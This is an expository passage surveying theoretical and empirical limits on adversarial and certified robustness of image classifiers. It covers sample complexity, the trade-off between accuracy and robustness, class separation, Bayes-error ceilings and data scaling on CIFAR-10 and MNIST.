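An example shows where the √d comes from. Let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every entry of θ be 1 or −1. After one training example, each weight is ±1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. The score of a new point favours the correct label by a margin of 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can reduce the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 40,700ε. At ε = 0.25, this cancels the average margin, and about half the points are misclassified.

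Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in each weight to 1. The same attack then lowers the lead by only about 2,900. Reducing the noise this far requires σ² examples, a number that can grow in proportion to √d.

The result depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, which helps explain why robustness is easier to achieve there and why the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues learned thresholds.

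CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut. An adversarially trained network classified almost all of the training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

### A distribution in which robustness costs accuracy

In the Gaussian model, enough data solves the problem. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution in which no amount of data does. The label y is again +1 or −1. The input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

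- x₁ equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} each come from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Each weak feature alone barely helps predict the label, but their average predicts it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03y, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ withstands this attack, but its accuracy is only 95%.

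The theorem covers every classifier. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy at any ℓ∞ radius of 2η or more is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of points. Since the classifier errs on at most 1% of all points, it errs on at most a fifth of these, so it usually follows the weak features when the two kinds disagree.
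2. The attacker takes a point whose strong feature is right and shifts all its weak features by 2η towards the other class. The result looks exactly like a point from the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
3. The classifier therefore assigns at least four fifths of the attacked points to the other class. At most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, remain correct. Counting the other 5% of points does not raise this maximum.

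The argument requires a strong feature (x₁) that is sometimes wrong, weak features that together are more reliable than x₁, and a radius large enough to reverse the weak features. If x₁ were always right, there would be no trade-off.

Tsipras and colleagues also found that, compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised the clean accuracy of image classifiers when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when there were more.

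### The distance between classes

Real images may or may not resemble this distribution. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images from different classes come to each other. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images with different labels, and between a test image and a training image with a different label. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

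| Dataset | Training to training | Test to training | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and some very noisy ones, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. Balls of radius r around two images cannot overlap if the images are more than 2r apart. On CIFAR-10, the balls around training images from different classes therefore stay separate up to a radius of about 0.106, or 27/255, which is more than three times the usual radius of 8/255.

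Yang and colleagues proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and predict the class with the lowest value. At an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so f_y stays lowest.

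The distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed does not meet this condition. Its Gaussian features are unbounded, so points from the two classes can be arbitrarily close together. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on image datasets comes from current training methods rather than from the data.

Their theorem does not provide a way to train the classifier, because computing the distances requires knowing every image in each class, including images nobody has collected. Using only the training images turns the method into nearest-neighbour classification, which can misclassify a test image that is far from every training image of the wrong class but even further from those of its own. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the classes may be closer together in the full distributions.

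*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) had approached the same question by calculating the lowest error any classifier can have under attack. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to find the largest share of the two classes that can form pairs with overlapping balls. No classifier is robust on both images in such a pair. According to Yang and colleagues, this minimum error is zero on standard datasets at typical radii. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such calculations from counting errors to other losses, including cross-entropy, which is common in training.

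For the standard images at the usual ℓ∞ radii, the distances between classes do not prevent a CRA of 100%. The difficulty is learning a classifier that is also robust on new images. Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy under PGD of about 93% on training images and 44% on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed such gaps. With the adversarial training method TRADES, it cut the gap from 43 to 26 points and raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%.

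### The Bayes-error ceiling

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, by Zhang and Sun, argues that the data do impose a ceiling. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on unperturbed inputs. It is above zero if some inputs can belong to more than one class. For example, if 70% of the animals that could have produced a certain blurry photograph are dogs and 30% are cats, the best guess is "dog", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs:

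β = E[ 1 − maxₖ P(class k | x) ]

Requiring robustness adds to the error, because each image's label must then also apply to all the points around it. Zhang and Sun represent this by blurring the density of each class, which describes how likely its images are at each point. They replace the density at each point with the average over a ball of radius ε around it. Blurring spreads each class into regions occupied by other classes, and they prove that it can never lower the Bayes error.

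They calculate the ceiling on CRA in four steps:

1. Estimate the density of each class from the dataset.
2. Blur the densities over the ball and assign every point to the class with the highest blurred density.
3. Count all the probability within ε of a boundary between classes as impossible to certify.
4. Add the remaining label uncertainty elsewhere, and subtract the total from 100%.

Suppose each input is a single pixel, with one class spread evenly from 0 to 1, the other spread evenly from 1 to 2, and a perturbation radius of 0.1. The Bayes error is zero because the classes only touch at 1. But 10% of the inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, within 0.1 of the boundary, so no classifier can have certified robust accuracy above 90%.

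Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation for the image datasets, which places a small bump of probability on every known image and adds up the bumps for each class. The paper's abstract reports a ceiling of 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. The main text gives an unavoidable error of 32.7%, which implies a ceiling of 67.3%.

The paper compares this ceiling of 67.49% with a CRA of 53.89% from early convex-relaxation training and 62.84% from SABR. In 2026, Melis and colleagues reached 65.08%, the best figure so far at the same radius. If the ceiling is right, no training algorithm can raise CRA at 2/255 by more than another 2.4 points. The ceiling falls as the radius grows, but the best CRA at 8/255 is about 40%, so far below 67.49% that the 2/255 ceiling explains little of the shortfall.

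### How well the ceiling holds up

The calculation works well when the data's probability density is known. On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the classes overlap, with a Bayes error of 8.54%. At radius 0.15, the upper limit on certified robust accuracy is 85.72%, and a network that Zhang and Sun trained for certification reached 84.24%.

On CIFAR-10, the ceiling conflicts with the measured distance between classes. The closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, about 27 times the radius of 2/255, so blurring the dataset itself by that radius creates no overlap between classes. Zhang and Sun also prove that the Bayes error is zero unless identical inputs can have different labels. The overlap that produces the ceiling must therefore come from the estimated densities between the known images.

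Those estimates depend on the width of the bumps. Suppose there are two classes, each with one known image, and the images lie at 0 and 1 on a line. The estimated Bayes error is 16% with Gaussian bumps of width 0.5 and practically zero with bumps of width 0.1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and each class has only 5,000 training images, so the data provide very little information about the density between those images.

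In response to the finding on class separation, Zhang and Sun argue that photographs lose information, which makes some labels uncertain. They cite CIFAR-10H, a set of new human labels in which annotators disagreed on more than a third of the images. But disagreement by a few annotators does not make an image impossible to classify. If it did, the limit would apply even to unperturbed images, yet ordinary networks match the official label on 95% of CIFAR-10 test images.

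Their own estimate of label uncertainty is also much smaller than the 32.7% loss they predict. They put the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 at no more than 5.2%. Under a stricter definition of robustness, in which every neighbouring input must also receive its own true label, they calculate the minimum robust error by multiplying the Bayes error by C/(C − 1) for C classes. With ten classes, this gives 5.8%, which limits robust accuracy to about 94%. The other 27 points of the predicted loss come from blurring the estimated densities.

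The formula, as printed, can also overestimate the minimum error. If the second class in the one-pixel example is moved to spread from 1.21 to 2.21, a boundary at 1.105 is more than 0.1 from every input, so a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists. The formula still gives an unavoidable error of about 2%, because it weights the region near the boundary by the blurred density, which is positive even where no real inputs occur.

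Attacks provide another, weaker check. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues trained a network that withstood AutoAttack on 73.62% of the CIFAR-10 test images. If no classifier can exceed 67.49%, AutoAttack must have missed adversarial examples on at least 6% of the test images. That is possible, since an exact verifier once found that PGD had missed at least 7.8% on MNIST. However, other networks withstand strong attacks on about 74% of the images at 8/255, a radius four times as large, where the ceiling should be lower.

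The 67.49% figure is therefore better treated as an estimate under particular assumptions than as a proven limit. A sound certified robust accuracy above 67.49% at the same radius would refute it.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) applies the Bayes-error approach to probabilistic robustness, a weaker requirement. An input meets this requirement if the chance that a random nearby point is an adversarial example is below a set tolerance. Such an input can still have adversarial examples within the radius, so it does not necessarily count towards CRA.

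### Small features in real images

Even if the classes are far enough apart, the features that distinguish them most easily may be too faint for a robust classifier to use. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, by Prach and Lampert, tested this on CIFAR-10 with principal component analysis. This method describes each image by its position along 3,072 directions, ordered from most to least variation across the images.

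Prach and Lampert removed some of these directions from the images, then trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what remained, certifying the latter at ℓ2 radius 36/255. The figures are percentages on test images.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | CRA, Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
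| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |

Directions 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy from them. A robust network can hardly use them, because a small perturbation can overwrite them. These directions resemble the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution.

But these faint directions are not the main reason for low CRA. Removing them lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by only 3 points and leaves CRA almost unchanged. With the first 512 directions alone, CRA is still 30 points below an ordinary network's accuracy. Some of that gap may come from faint patterns within those directions, which this experiment cannot separate out.

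*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a related theoretical result for models whose loss is linear in their features. In these models, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust features and would disappear without them. The paper leaves open how to replace those features with robust ones without losing accuracy.

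### A robust classifier that nobody can learn

Prach and Lampert also proved that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. Their theorem, called "No Free Robustness", uses the following construction for a training set of n examples:

1. Choose d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
2. Set each of the first d − 1 features to +1 or −1 at random.
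3. Choose a random rule that assigns a label, +1 or −1, to every combination of these features.
4. Set the last feature to a tiny number δ times the label.

A classifier can be accurate using only the sign of the last feature. A perturbation of size δ can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to predict the label from the other features. The rule for doing so follows no pattern, so learning it requires training examples of every combination of their values.

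For a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, d is 23 and there are about 4.2 million combinations, of which the training set covers at most 1.2%. Any algorithm can only guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. But someone who knew the rule could write a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.

The number of examples needed doubles with each added feature, which is much faster than the √d growth in Schmidt and colleagues' result. The rule is deliberately as hard as possible to learn, whereas real images follow patterns. The theorem therefore shows that the data requirement can grow this fast, but not that it must for CIFAR-10.

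### How CRA grows with more data

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, keeping total computation constant by making more passes over the smaller subsets. At ℓ2 radius 36/255, each doubling of the training set raised CRA by about 5 points. Increasing only the computation had a much smaller effect, which shrank as the computation grew.

The networks had enough capacity to fit their training images. Without data augmentation, a fully connected network reached an almost perfect CRA on the training images even at radius 1, but a much lower CRA on test images. The restrictions on Lipschitz networks did not prevent good generalization either. Depending only on the loss, one design reached either 93.2% clean accuracy with no CRA or 76.8% clean accuracy with a CRA of 61.7%.

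Prach and Lampert offer a tentative explanation for the steady gain per doubling. If the result on a test image depends mainly on its few nearest training images, the chance that the n-th training image is one of them is proportional to 1/n. The sum of these chances grows with the logarithm of n, so each doubling of n adds about the same amount.

At 5 points per doubling, closing a 20-point gap would take four doublings, or 16 times the data. For CIFAR-10, that means 800,000 training images instead of 50,000. There are several reasons not to rely on this estimate.

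The rate comes from subsets of CIFAR-10 and may not continue beyond the full set. CRA cannot exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually, and it already does on MNIST. The rate also applies to only one ℓ2 radius, so it does not show how much extra data would help at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, where CRA is lowest.

Training on generated images partly tests whether the data limit certified robust accuracy. Prach and Lampert cite several groups, including Altstidl and colleagues, who raised robust accuracy by training on additional images from diffusion models. The expected gain assumes 5 points for each doubling of the original 50,000 images, but the two Lipschitz networks below gained much less per doubling.

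| Network | Generated images | Doublings | Expected gain | Actual gain | CRA reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 1 million | 4.4 | 22 | 8.3 | 78.1 |
| BRONet | 4 million | 6.3 | 32 | 7.7 | 78.3 |

At the 5-point rate, BRONet's CRA would rise from 70.6% to above 100%. Generated images may be of lower quality than new photographs and add less variety. Prach and Lampert also found that the gains diminish if the network stays the same size. This fits the results for LipNeXt, where a larger network improved CRA at all three radii only when trained with generated data.

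The generated images also add information from outside CIFAR-10. For the 78.1% result, the developers filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images. The improvement therefore does not show what a network could learn from the original images alone.

Collecting enough real images to cover the space would not be practical. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 28 independent ways. At that dimension, doubling the dataset brings the nearest training image only about 2.4% closer. They calculate that a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10³¹ images for typical neighbours to be within an ℓ2 distance of about 1. Neural networks use data more efficiently, but Prach and Lampert report that a 2024 study of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks also concluded that current techniques would need an unreasonable amount of computation to match human performance on CIFAR-10.
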